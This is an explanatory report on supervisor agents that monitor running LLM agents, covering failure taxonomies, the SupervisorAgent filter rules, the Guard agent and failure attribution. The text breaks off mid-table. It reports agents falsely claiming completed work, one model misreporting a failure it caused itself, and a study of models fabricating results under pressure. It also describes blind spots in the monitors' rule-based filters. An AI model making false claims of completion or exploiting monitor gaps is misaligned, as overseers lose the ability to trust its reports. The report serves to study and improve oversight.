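# Supervisor agents that check a running LLM agent and decide whether to continue or intervene

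## How LLM agents work, how they fail and what a supervisor decides

A supervisor agent is a software component, usually a second large language model (LLM), that checks an LLM agent's work while the agent is running. It reads the user's request and the record of what the agent has done so far, then lets the agent continue, changes something in the run, or ends it. Developers add supervisors because agents that are able to do a task still fail at it in mundane ways, such as repeating a step that produced nothing new, entering the wrong date in a booking form, or reporting a job as done when part of it is unfinished.

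### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a system that uses the model to choose actions toward a goal, with each action's outcome informing the next choice. Most of these actions are tool calls. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run, such as a flight search or a mail program, and a tool call consists of the function's name and its arguments (a date, a price limit, an address).

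OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user without requesting another tool call. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeating until the task is complete. In OpenAI's loop, however, "complete" only means that the model has stopped requesting tools. The loop itself doesn't check the result against the request, so the software can't distinguish a run that ends too early from one that ends well.

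The model's input also includes the agent's earlier steps. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, every call to the model contains the whole conversation so far, including all earlier tool calls and results, according to GitHub's *The agent loop*. An early mistake therefore stays in the model's input at every later step.

In this report, the *executor* is the LLM agent that does the task by calling tools and reading their results. The *user query* is the user's original request, including all its requirements. The *trace* is the ordered record of all reasoning, tool calls, results and errors in a run. *Execution memory* is whatever the system keeps of the trace for later steps, whether whole or condensed. The *supervisor* is a separate component that reads the user query and execution memory during the run and returns a *verdict*.

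### A flight booking in eight steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight on Friday for under $300 and to email the confirmation. Friday is 11 December. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search flights: 11 December, direct only | Two of five airlines have answered; cheapest fare so far $312 |
| 2 | Search flights: same arguments | All five have answered; cheapest fare $248, flight 482 |
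| 3 | Get details of flight 482 | Direct, runs daily, free seats on 11 December |
| 4 | Hold a seat: flight 482, 12 December | 20-minute hold for Saturday 12 December, $265 |
| 5 | Enter passenger details | Details complete |
| 6 | Pay for the seat on hold | Booking confirmed, $265, no refunds |
| 7 | Write an email to the user with the confirmation | Draft saved |
| 8 | None: final message to the user | "I have booked your Friday flight and emailed you the confirmation." |

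Step 2 repeats step 1 exactly, which is correct because the first search had not finished. The real error is in step 4, but no error message appears because the argument is a valid date, the tool accepts it, and the price stays below $300. Both claims in step 8 are false, since the seat is for Saturday and the email is still a draft.

A correction between steps 4 and 6 costs nothing because the hold lapses after 20 minutes, but after step 6 it costs $265.

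### The decision and the four questions behind it

Write *q* for the user query and *m*ₜ for the execution memory after step *t*. The supervisor is then a function

*S*(*q*, *m*ₜ) → {continue, intervene, stop}.

The executor takes the same two inputs and returns the next action. The supervisor has only the query and the memory, and cannot look at the airline's database or the user's mailbox directly. If the memory condenses step 4 to "held a seat on flight 482", leaving out the date, the supervisor cannot tell that the date was wrong.

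In the example, a good supervisor returns *continue* after steps 1 to 3 and *intervene* after step 4. An intervention is any change to the run, from a one-line hint ("the hold is for Saturday") to undoing a step. If nobody has caught the error by step 8, the supervisor should treat the executor's final message as a proposal to end the run and refuse it. The supervisor returns *stop* when the task is finished or when it is hopeless, as it would be if no airline sold a direct Friday flight for under $300. Intervening is also risky, because a mistaken correction can ruin a run that would have succeeded.

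Four questions lie behind the verdict. Is the run progressing? Is it looping? Are the tools used correctly? Is the task finished?

The first two are easy to confuse. A *loop* is the repetition of the same or equivalent actions without new results. *Stagnation* is activity that varies but brings the task no closer to completion, for instance an executor that reads the baggage rules of one airline after another and never holds a seat. Repeating an action is not a loop if it produces new results. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, counts a step as repetition only if the agent goes back over the same sub-goal with the same tool and target and the state has not materially changed. Under that definition, step 2 of the flight run is not repetition, because more airlines had answered in the meantime.

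A tool call can go wrong in two ways. It may be malformed, with a missing argument or a tool that does not exist, in which case the environment usually returns an error. Or it may be well formed but wrong for the query, as in step 4. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, lists a nearly identical failure, in which agents select a flight without meeting the requested price, date or currency.

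An agent can also misjudge whether its task is complete. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates *premature termination*, where the agent stops before the task is done, from *termination miss*, where it continues after the task is done. A termination miss wastes steps and can also undo the result, since an agent that keeps clicking after reaching the right state can lose it.

*Sentry* (2026), a system for recovering from agent failures during a run, divides failures in much the same way. It has one category for invalid actions and another for lack of progress, which includes looping, stalled planning and stopping too early or too late. It adds a category for claims and actions that the agent's observations do not support. The sentence in step 8 would belong in that category, although a supervisor would most likely find it when checking whether the task is finished.

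### Checking and delegating

"Supervisor" has two meanings in this field. In many systems with several agents, the supervisor is the agent that assigns the work. For example, Ge and colleagues describe Claude Research, Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent delegates searches to parallel subagents and combines their findings. The supervisor in the flight example judges a run in progress and doesn't assign work. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this second sense, for a component that monitors agents in real time without changing their core logic.

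One component can do both. A lead agent, for example, is checking when it reads a subagent's report and sends it back. The subject here is checking, whichever component does it.

The checker's capability matters. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, attempt one command-line task 32 times, and it succeeded once. When the same model graded those attempts, it scored 31 as successes, and the one it ranked highest passed the real test only 3% of the time. GLM-5.2, a far larger model, picked out the successful attempt from the same pool. This is a single task, chosen as an illustration, but it shows why a check by an equally weak model may add little.

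### How often agents fail in these ways

The usual reference for agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri and Pan (2025). Annotators read 150 traces closely and sorted the failures into 14 modes. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when annotators always agree). OpenAI's o1 model then used these modes to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

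Step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures the annotator labelled. Agents being unaware that they should stop accounted for 12.4%, and premature termination for 6.2%. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2%, and incorrect verification, where the agent checks its work but gets the check wrong, for 9.1%. Together these five types make up just over half of the labelled failures, and all five fall under the questions about looping and completion.

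The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so they are shares of labelled failures, not of runs. Loops account for 15.7% of the labelled failures, but the share of runs that get stuck in a loop may be different. The traces come from teams of agents, which can also fail by misunderstanding one another, unlike a single executor. The models were mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are old by now.

Several counts from 2026 change this picture. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), including Cemri and Pan, applied the same taxonomy to 310 traces of agents using three models to diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs showed an average of 2.6 distinct failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. More usefully, they also examined successful runs, and over 90% of those with the third model, Kimi-K2,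 contained step repetition. Repetition can be a normal part of this work, since an engineer or agent checking whether a service is recovering queries the same metric several times.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for this comparison for the same three models. With Gemini-3-Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones, so a supervisor that intervened on every repetition would have interrupted a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. Incorrect verification appeared in only 14% of successful traces but 66% of failed ones. The gap was narrower for GPT-OSS-120B (50% against 94%), so a supervisor that relied on even this signal would have flagged half of the successful runs. Sebin and colleagues seem undecided about how serious incorrect verification is, since their article names it as the most prominent fatal flaw and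 later lists it among the recoverable ones.

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models. It ran agents twice on each task of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks, and had a model assign each failed run its main cause. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 47–60% of failures were in verification, which here includes premature termination. Step repetition was the main cause of only 0–7% of their failures, compared with 23% for the paper's own 32-billion-parameter model. Opus tended to run a check that was too shallow (36% of its failures), while GPT-5.3-Codex more often ran no proper check at all (47%).

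Loops still occur in some agents. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) studied Nemotron-3.5, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on a later version of the same benchmark and found a repeated step in 45% of its trajectories. Much of the difference between 45% and 0–7% probably comes from how the studies counted loops. Sandha and colleagues counted every run that contained repetition, whereas Hua and colleagues counted only runs that failed because of it.

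Repetition remains a leading cause of failure on websites, even by the stricter count. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) assigned a primary cause to each of 102 failed runs of GPT 5.5. In 32 of them, the agent scrolled back and forth until it used up its 25 steps or the run failed in another way. Another seven repeated an action exactly and three repeated a search. Together, these make up 41% of the failures. In 13 other runs the agent answered too early, and in six it got a value or entity wrong, the type of error in step 4 of the flight run. In *WebArena-Pro*, 878 of 1,683 unsuccessful runs reached the limit of 50 steps. It is unclear how many of those were loops, since an agent can also use up its steps on slow but varied work.

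Agents in many settings claim to have finished tasks when they have not. Sandha and colleagues found that 69.7% of Nemotron-3.5's claims of completion were correct. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle a patient's case over many steps, found a similar error rate, with 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32%) coming from runs that had not reached every required outcome. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, includes a case similar to the flight example. GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare and arrival time of a ride but stopped at the final "Request" button without confirming the booking.

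*BABA-Bench* also suggests that a supervisor that catches such claims will often need to do more than tell the agent its work is incomplete. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called its finish function with required work still open, and only 219 ran out of actions. The agents gave up mainly because they had not found the route to the outcome. With a verified route, the strict pass rate of Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and that of Muse Spark 1.2 from 44.0% to 97.2%.

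## A complete supervisor taken step by step

Lin and colleagues presented SupervisorAgent at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as a way to cut the cost of multi-agent systems. They published its rules, thresholds and prompts, so a reader can follow a step from the executor's tool call to the supervisor's verdict. Most of their tests use smolagents, an open-source library in which a manager agent hands sub-tasks such as web searches to other agents. The main benchmark is GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants with questions at three levels of difficulty. Each question has one clear answer. On GAIA, the executors and the supervisor mostly ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

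### What the supervisor receives

SupervisorAgent runs as a callback, a function that the software calls automatically after every step an agent takes. If the step needs review, the function assembles what Lin and colleagues call the context window:

*W* = (agent name, global task, local task, local trace, step summary).

The global task is the user query. The local task is the part that the manager has assigned to this agent, such as finding the cheapest direct flight on Friday. The local trace lists the agent's recent actions with summaries of their results, and the step summary covers the latest action. When checking whether an agent is wasting effort, the supervisor also receives the global trace, which records all the agents' interactions. A search that looks reasonable in one agent's own trace may repeat a search that another agent has already tried.

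### A filter without a language model

A model call after every step would eat up the savings, so a filter of fixed rules picks the steps for review. The filter contains no language model. It applies three rules in order, and the first match determines the kind of review:

1. The step ended in an explicit error, such as a failed tool call or a crash in the agent's code.
2. The agent has taken a multiple of 8 steps, or its last 5 tool calls were identical. Either counts as possible inefficiency.
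3. The observation, meaning the text that the tool returned, is longer than 3,000 characters.

These settings are for GAIA. On several benchmarks with shorter tasks, the periodic check comes every 4 steps and 3 identical calls are enough. The error rule exempts known minor tool failures that the executor can handle itself.

The order has side effects. If a long web page arrives on step 8, the filter sends it to the inefficiency review, which cannot shorten it, so the executor gets the whole page.

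The paper's written description and pseudocode differ on two points. The description begins with an additional rule that the supervisor condenses a sub-agent's final report for the manager. It also defines a hard loop as identical actions with identical observations, whereas the pseudocode compares only the tool calls. An agent paging through a long document repeats the same "page down" call but gets new text each time, so the pseudocode flags it and the description's loop rule does not.

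A step that matches no rule goes ahead. Lin and colleagues describe this as approval by default, but no model has read the step. In the flight run, step 2 repeats step 1 and correctly passes, because the repetition rule requires five identical calls. Step 4, which places the hold for the wrong day, also passes because it caused no error, the reply was short, and the periodic check runs only every 8 steps. The first review comes at step 8, if the executor's final message counts as a step, and by then the executor has paid $265. With a check every 4 steps, the supervisor would have reviewed the wrong hold, but only by chance.

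### The four actions

The supervisor returns a short analysis, one action and any text the action needs. *Approve* leaves the run as it is. *Provide_guidance* adds a hint to the end of the observation. *Correct_observation* replaces the observation and includes a note telling the executor about the change. *Run_verification* sends a question to a separate agent with its own tools and adds that agent's findings to the observation.

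The kind of review limits the choice:

| Kind of review | What the supervisor receives | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Error | *W* | provide_guidance, correct_observation, run_verification |
| Possible inefficiency | *W* and the global trace | approve, provide_guidance |
| Long observation | The observation alone | correct_observation |
| Sub-agent's final report | *W*, with the full report as the step summary | correct_observation |

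The supervisor has to intervene after an error because the prompt rules out approval. Under the prompt, a flag for possible inefficiency is only a reason to look closer. The supervisor infers the agent's plan, judges whether each step yields something new, and considers whether letting the agent finish with its current approach would take less work than interrupting it and switching it to a better one. An agent on page 10 of a 13-page table should continue, even if a search would have been quicker from the start. This rule is sensible because successful runs often contain repetition.

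Lin and colleagues allow at most two guidance interventions per sub-task, because a hint may fail to break a loop and further hints would only add delay. None of SupervisorAgent's four actions ends a run or rejects a final answer. After two hints, an agent that is still stuck continues until something else stops it, such as its own step limit.

The review of long observations, which Lin and colleagues call purification, is closer to preprocessing than to an assessment of the run. In the formal definition every review uses *W*, but the compression prompt contains only the observation and an instruction to assume nothing about the agent's goal. The aim is to keep anything that might be useful. The model strips scripts and styling from web pages, keeps the text and links, and tightens plain prose while preserving names, numbers and dates. It cannot judge whether the run is going well because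 it never receives the user query.

### The dog-harness question

One question from GAIA's hardest level comes with a photo of dogs wearing harnesses. The harness brand publishes stories from its ambassadors, and the question asks which meat is mentioned in the story added on 8 December 2022.

Without a supervisor, the first search agent paged down ten times and stopped without finding the story. A second tried archived versions of the brand's website and paged down seven more times. A third ran eight web searches, extending to social media. The system's final answer was "Unable to determine".

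With the supervisor, a search agent also began paging through a blog, this one 82 pages long. The supervisor saw no sign that the right post was near and told the agent to search for the story by its date instead. When the filter flagged the agent a second time, the supervisor let it continue. The agent then handed in a report of 47,902 characters, which the supervisor condensed to 1,438, including the answer, "bacon". The log also lists eight "basic extractions", apparently the compression of long pages. Of the supervisor's eleven actions in total, only one changed the agent's direction.

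The case is weaker evidence for the supervisor than it looks, because the hint, though good, does not explain why one run succeeded and the other didn't. The unsupervised run searched the website of a brand called RC Pets, while the supervised run searched Ruffwear's, where it found the story. The unsupervised run had probably gone wrong before any paging, when it identified the harnesses in the photo. Naming the wrong brand causes no error message, and the filter has no rule to detect it. If SupervisorAgent had been watching that run, it would presumably have flagged the paging and suggested searching for the RC Pets story by date, which would also have failed.

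### Results on GAIA

Accuracy on GAIA was 50.91% both with and without the supervisor. The percentages fit 84 correct answers out of 165 in each case, but the two sets of 84 differ, because the count fell from 46 to 44 at level 2 and rose from 5 to 7 at level 3. With only one total for each system, we can't tell how many wrong answers the supervisor corrected, how many correct answers it made wrong, and how many results would have changed on a rerun without it.

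Average use fell 29.68%, from about 528,000 tokens per question to 371,000. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for. The supervised figure includes about 57,000 tokens that the supervisor itself used, roughly 15% of the total. The saving was 13.48% at level 1 and about 30% or more at the two harder levels. Token use also became more predictable, with 63% less variance at level 2. However, the average run time rose 37.27%, from 234 to 321 seconds.

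The size of the token saving is less certain than its reported precision implies. It was 16.62% when Lin and colleagues gave each system two attempts per question, and 26.45% with three. If the two-attempt figures are averages over both attempts, the second attempt alone used about as many tokens with the supervisor (408,000) as without it (407,000).

They also switched off one component at a time. The number of correct answers in this table follows from the percentages:

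| System | Accuracy | Correct of 165 | Tokens saved | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50.91% | 84 | – | – |
| Full SupervisorAgent | 50.91% | 84 | 29.68% | 37.27% |
| Without error correction | 47.88% | 79 | 32.88% | 20.01% |
| Without guidance | 48.48% | 80 | 31.10% | 16.24% |
| Without purification | 49.70% | 82 | 15.96% | 0.96% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that correction and guidance are necessary for accuracy, but their evidence is thin. Removing them lowered the score by five and four questions respectively, while the standard error of a score near 50% on 165 questions is about four percentage points, or six questions. The version without purification still has error correction and guidance, the parts where a model judges the run. It answered 82 questions correctly, compared with 84 with no supervisor. On this benchmark, there is no sign that the supervisor's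 judgements made the executors more accurate.

### Where the saving comes from

Purification is the only component whose removal reduced the saving, cutting it by almost half. Removing either correction or guidance slightly increased the saving. Purification also accounts for nearly all of the delay, since the version without it ran about as fast as the unsupervised system. The clearest source of the saving is therefore shorter observations rather than better decisions about when to continue or intervene.

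The length rule probably applies to most web pages. A copy of a smolagents research agent on Hugging Face reads the web in views of 5,120 characters. If SupervisorAgent's tests used the same setting, every full view exceeded the 3,000-character threshold. The eight extractions in the dog-harness case are consistent with this. Shortening a page saves tokens in later steps too, because the page stays in the agent's context.

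Savings of this kind do not require a supervisor. *The Complexity Trap*, a 2025 paper, compared ways of shortening a coding agent's context. It found that masking observations, which needs no extra model call to summarise them, had the lowest cost per task in four of five setups. The SupervisorAgent tests did not include a comparison with masking, but it would be the natural baseline for the purification step.

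Some evidence suggests that verdicts matter more in runs that use very many tokens. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ten most token-intensive questions at each level. Accuracy rose from 40.00% to 46.67%, which is two more correct answers out of 30, and token use fell by 50.13%. Without purification, token use still fell by 41.11%. But if they chose the questions by token use in the same unsupervised runs that served as the baseline, part of this fall would have happened anyway, because a question that uses unusually many tokens in one run tends to use fewer in the next.

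*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reports that in failed GAIA runs that set off a warning, agents used 47–64% of their tokens after the first warning, depending on the GAIA level. A supervisor that could recognise hopeless runs and end them would save some of those tokens, but SupervisorAgent can only give the agent in such a run a hint.

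### What shortening can lose

On five other benchmarks, Lin and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for both the executors and the supervisor. Token use fell on all five, by 5.60% to 23.74%. Results improved slightly on three. The largest gain, from 30.00% to 36.67% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, is two problems out of 30. Accuracy fell from 85.68% to 84.43% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and the score on DROP, which tests reading comprehension, fell from 81.08 to 79.80.

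Lin and colleagues suspect that the small losses come from compressing too much. They also report that apparently useless parts of a web page can help an agent. The HTML structure shows how parts of the page are related, and a truncation mark shows that there is more to read. Without that mark, an agent may assume it has the whole document and stop looking. The compression prompt partly prevents such problems by preserving the lines that give the page's address and the agent's position in it.

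Very long observations are riskier to compress. In OAgents, another of the multi-agent frameworks tested, a single observation could exceed 200,000 characters, and the supervisor could omit or invent details. In the flight example, the supervisor would introduce the error it was meant to prevent if it compressed the fare list and dropped the word "Saturday" beside a $265 fare. Because OAgents normally returns long outputs, the threshold there was raised to 10,000 characters. On the 30 expensive questions, the supervised version of OAgents matched the original's accuracy and used 39.36% fewer tokens.

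### Errors that no rule catches

The filter responds to a step's surface features: an error message, a step count, a repeated call or a long text. A step with a wrong date, a misread photo or a false claim of completion may have none of these features. The periodic check may catch such an error by chance, but its prompt is about efficiency, and the error may already have caused damage by then.

The weakness is likely to grow as executors improve. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models triggered error correction more often, through basic faults such as malformed tool calls. With Qwen3-235B, this raised the supervisor's own token use and left a smaller net saving than with GPT-4.1. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, and they warn that the filter may then call the supervisor too rarely to catch subtle logic errors. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4.1, so under the same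 rules the filter would probably call the supervisor mostly for long pages and routine checks.

Lowering the length threshold would not catch the wrong date, because it would only send more text to the compression model, which does not look for mistakes. Performance on the 30 expensive questions also changed little across a wide range of length thresholds, with slight peaks at 1,000 and 5,000 characters. To catch the error, the filter would need a rule about the action itself, such as requiring a review before any payment. Lin and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed rules with a learned filter but did not build one.

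### AWorld's Guard agent

*Profile-Aware Maneuvering* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that has no filter. The supervisor, called the Guard agent, is part of the open-source agent framework AWorld, and the executor calls it like any other tool. The executor's instructions require it to call the Guard agent while reviewing its thinking, but the executor chooses when to call and writes the question.

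In one logged case, the executor noticed that its crossword answers did not fit together and sent them to the Guard. The Guard pointed out that the last letter of LASIK had to match the first letter of PEST, and explained that the executor had misunderstood where crossing words meet. This arrangement works well when the executor already suspects a problem, but the executor in the flight run did not. A compulsory review might still have caught the date, but only if the executor had requested it before paying and included the date in its question.

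The Guard looks for gaps in the reasoning, and its prompt forbids it to judge whether information from a search is authentic. Xie and colleagues list fact-checking as future work. Lin and colleagues describe the Guard as mainly a tool for factual verification, but its prompt does not support this.

On 109 GAIA questions, accuracy was 61.47% for the executor alone, 66.97% with the Guard, and 70.95% when the Guard also received a profile of the executor's known weaknesses. To make the profile, Xie and colleagues had a model compare the executor's earlier logs with reference solutions and list the executor's typical mistakes. The profile is a text file that an engineer can read and edit, with entries such as a warning that the executor tends to miscount by one. It is an easy way to focus a supervisor's checks, though its value depends on whether the same weaknesses appear in new tasks.

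Lin and colleagues compared both supervisors inside AWorld on the 30 expensive GAIA questions:

| System | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AWorld alone | 23.33% | 155,239 |
| AWorld with the Guard | 30.00% | 353,738 |
| AWorld with SupervisorAgent | 36.67% | 224,480 |

SupervisorAgent was more accurate than the Guard and used 36.54% fewer tokens. Each step up in accuracy is only two questions, so the ranking could easily change in another run. SupervisorAgent was also more accurate than AWorld alone but used 45% more tokens, whereas in smolagents it reduced token use.

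For this test, Lin and colleagues also removed SupervisorAgent's length rule and offered the supervisor as a service that AWorld's executor had to call while gathering information and reviewing its reasoning. Both supervisors depended on the executor to call them, so the comparison cannot show whether fixed rules trigger reviews at better moments than the executor does.

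## What the supervisor reads

Some supervisors read more of the run than SupervisorAgent's context window includes, and others read less. A supervisor can't detect an error if its input leaves out the relevant detail.

### Four kinds of record

The table shows what each kind of record might contain about step 4 of the flight run, where the executor held a seat for the wrong day.

| Record | What it might hold about step 4 | Main weakness |
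|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The executor's reasoning, the exact call and the tool's whole reply | Grows with every step |
| Rolling summary | "Held a seat on flight 482 for $265" | Missing details leave no mark |
| Structured step record | Tool: hold seat; flight: 482; date: 12 December; price: $265; status: success | Loses whatever has no field |
| Supervisor's own memory | "Told the executor after step 4 that the date was wrong" | Carries earlier misjudgements forward |

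A supervisor that reads the full trace after each step rereads the early steps many times. If every step adds *L* tokens, it reads *L* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens over *T* steps, or about 1.3 million for 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each. If it instead reads a 1,000-token summary and the latest step each time, it reads 100,000 tokens over the same run, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries.

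The extra detail often helps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of 220 failed runs and asked at which step each run went wrong. Each step record contained the agent's name, its complete input, its output and a log of any tool calls. Given these full records, a description of the system and the correct final answer, the model found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs and 17% with outputs alone. Inputs matter because the same output can be right or wrong depending on the instructions. For example, a hold for 12 December is a mistake if the user asked for the 11th.

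However, reading a full trace in segments works better than reading it all at once. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) splits long traces and has a model read one segment in full alongside short summaries of the others, then move on to the next. On a different set of failed runs, this method found the exact faulty step 52.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% when the model read each trace whole. It seems best to store the whole trace and show the supervisor only part of it in detail. The gain may be smaller during a live run, because DeFA's summaries also cover later segments, which don't exist yet when a supervisor has to decide.

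Structured records can be read by a small classifier that needs little compute. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) described each step of a maths solution by 26 features, including an LLM judge's scores on human-written criteria, estimates of the agent's uncertainty, and the step's place in the plan. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, used these features to predict whether the step had failed. Its average accuracy was 0.88 across four sets of problems. On one set, the three annotators agreed on only 973 of 1,975 steps, and Sung and colleagues kept only those, which probably made the classifier's job easier. Arithmetic also suits the method because every step has a known role and format. For a booking agent, by contrast, someone would have to decide in advance which details to record.

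### A summary that loses a requirement

Suppose the supervisor catches the wrong date after step 4, and the executor then books the right seat, on Friday 11 December for $248. The executor drafts the confirmation email but doesn't send it, and reports that the job is done. By now the conversation is long, and the software has condensed all of it, including the user's message.

| What the supervisor reads | Verdict |
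|---|---|
| "Book the cheapest direct flight on Friday for under $300 and email the confirmation." Flight 482 booked for 11 December, $248. Email draft saved. | Intervene: the email is still a draft |
| "User wants the cheapest direct Friday flight under $300." Flight 482 booked for 11 December, $248. Email draft saved. | Stop: task finished |

The second verdict is wrong, although it follows from the input. The booking meets every requirement in the summary, so a stronger model would probably reach the same verdict.

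Keeping the user query word for word, outside the summary, prevents this and adds a few dozen tokens. But a requirement the user adds halfway through, such as an aisle seat, is part of the trace, and the software may condense it with everything else. The system would need to copy each new requirement into the text it keeps word for word.

The full query doesn't help either if the summary turns "draft saved" into "emailed the confirmation".

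### Claims and evidence

A trace contains what the executor writes (its reasoning, plans and final message) and the results its tools return. The executor may claim "I have emailed you the confirmation" when the evidence from the mail tool is "Draft saved". A summary that blends the two sources can present the executor's claim as fact.

The supervisor in *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's claims separate from the evidence on screen. *GameBoyWorlds* tests agents on Game Boy games, with tasks such as activating a switch with a bomb. The supervisor splits the task into subgoals, and an executor works on one subgoal at a time, pressing one button per step, in attempts of at most five steps. When the executor declares a subgoal complete, the supervisor's prompt presents the executor's reason for stopping as a claim to verify. The supervisor summarises the screen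 images from the attempt in groups of up to eight, combines the summaries, and looks at the final screen before giving its verdict.

A failed attempt can also undo earlier progress, such as by closing a menu that an earlier subgoal opened. So after each failure, the supervisor compares the current screen with the screen from the moment it judged the last subgoal complete. The executor cannot declare the final subgoal complete. A program compares screen images to decide whether the task has succeeded.

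In the flight example, the equivalent of the final screen would be the airline's booking record and the user's Sent folder. The supervisor can't open either, so the system has to fetch both and put them into the execution memory before asking for a verdict.

Ashok and colleagues also tested how much a record of the environment helps the executor. Average task completion was 21.8% with no history, 23.3% with a list of the last five actions and a note on whether the screen changed, and 25.4% with one-sentence descriptions of what had changed after each action. The descriptions did better than no history in 19 of 27 comparisons and worse in six. Most of the differences were between one and four tasks, so the benefit is small, but it appeared in all three games. The same model writes the descriptions, so they are less reliable evidence than the screens.

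Evidence can also be genuine and still not support the executor's claim. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor that read only the results would have found the missing answers and might have accepted the claim. It would have needed to read the experiment's settings to find the real cause.

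### Memory across tasks

Some false claims look fine until the supervisor compares them with something from much earlier in the run. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases by simulating a consulting project for a startup. One model works through 14 linked tasks, from estimating the market to planning the launch, and a supervisor reviews each attempt. The simulation introduces problems that could lead the model to invent results, such as the loss of all the project's primary research.

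The supervisor keeps the most recent exchanges word for word, along with summaries of older ones and the task files. It also keeps three scores between −1 and 1 for its trust in the other model, its satisfaction with the work, and its comfort with the collaboration. A task is complete when the satisfaction score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the supervisor sends feedback and the model tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

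This memory lets the supervisor notice omissions and fabrications that span several tasks. For example, if survey data is lost during an early task and a later growth plan quotes a percentage from that survey, the plan looks convincing on its own. The supervisor can catch the fabrication only if it remembers the loss, so it will miss it if it relies on a summary that leaves the loss out. Even with a perfect memory, the supervisor can only detect contradictions, so it would accept an invented figure that is consistent with everything on file.

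Across 11 models, Xu and colleagues found that deception varied by model, became more common under pressure, and was associated with falling supervisor trust. They also found chains of deception, in which one misleading statement leads to further, more serious ones. A separate auditor, not the supervisor, identified the deceptive steps by reading the complete history after the project had ended. A falling trust score suggests that the supervisor noticed something was wrong, but doesn't show that the supervisor identified a particular false statement.

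A running trust score could also cause mistakes. The flight executor's first three steps were sound, so a supervisor that checked a trusted executor less closely might have missed the mistake in the fourth.

### Finding the faulty step

To correct a run, a supervisor has to know where it went wrong. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the decisive error in each run and the agent responsible for it. Formally, the decisive error is at step

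*t*\* = min{*t* : correcting the mistake at step *t* turns the failure into a success}.

In the flight run, this is step 4. Paying for the seat was also a mistake, but it came later.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often (53.5%), and going step by step found the exact step most often (14.2%). On logs from a hand-built system, the step-by-step method used about 88,000 tokens per log, five times as many as reading the whole log at once. On that system's longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps.

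The step-by-step method is closest to live supervision because the model judges each step before seeing the next. But in half the tests, the model also had the correct answer to the user's question, which a live supervisor lacks. Without that answer, step-by-step accuracy on the automatically generated systems fell from 25.5% to 15.3%, below the 19.1% expected from random guessing.

Agent accuracy is easier to score well on than step accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because the same agent may act many times. With a single executor, as in the flight run, only step accuracy is informative.

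Results improved considerably in 2026. DeFA, the method that reads traces in segments, first maps which earlier outputs each step uses. It then flags steps that may violate the task's requirements and traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. Finally, the model chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16 as the one to fix.

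Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods, including the three from Zhang and colleagues. These are the results with GLM-5.2 as the model:

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
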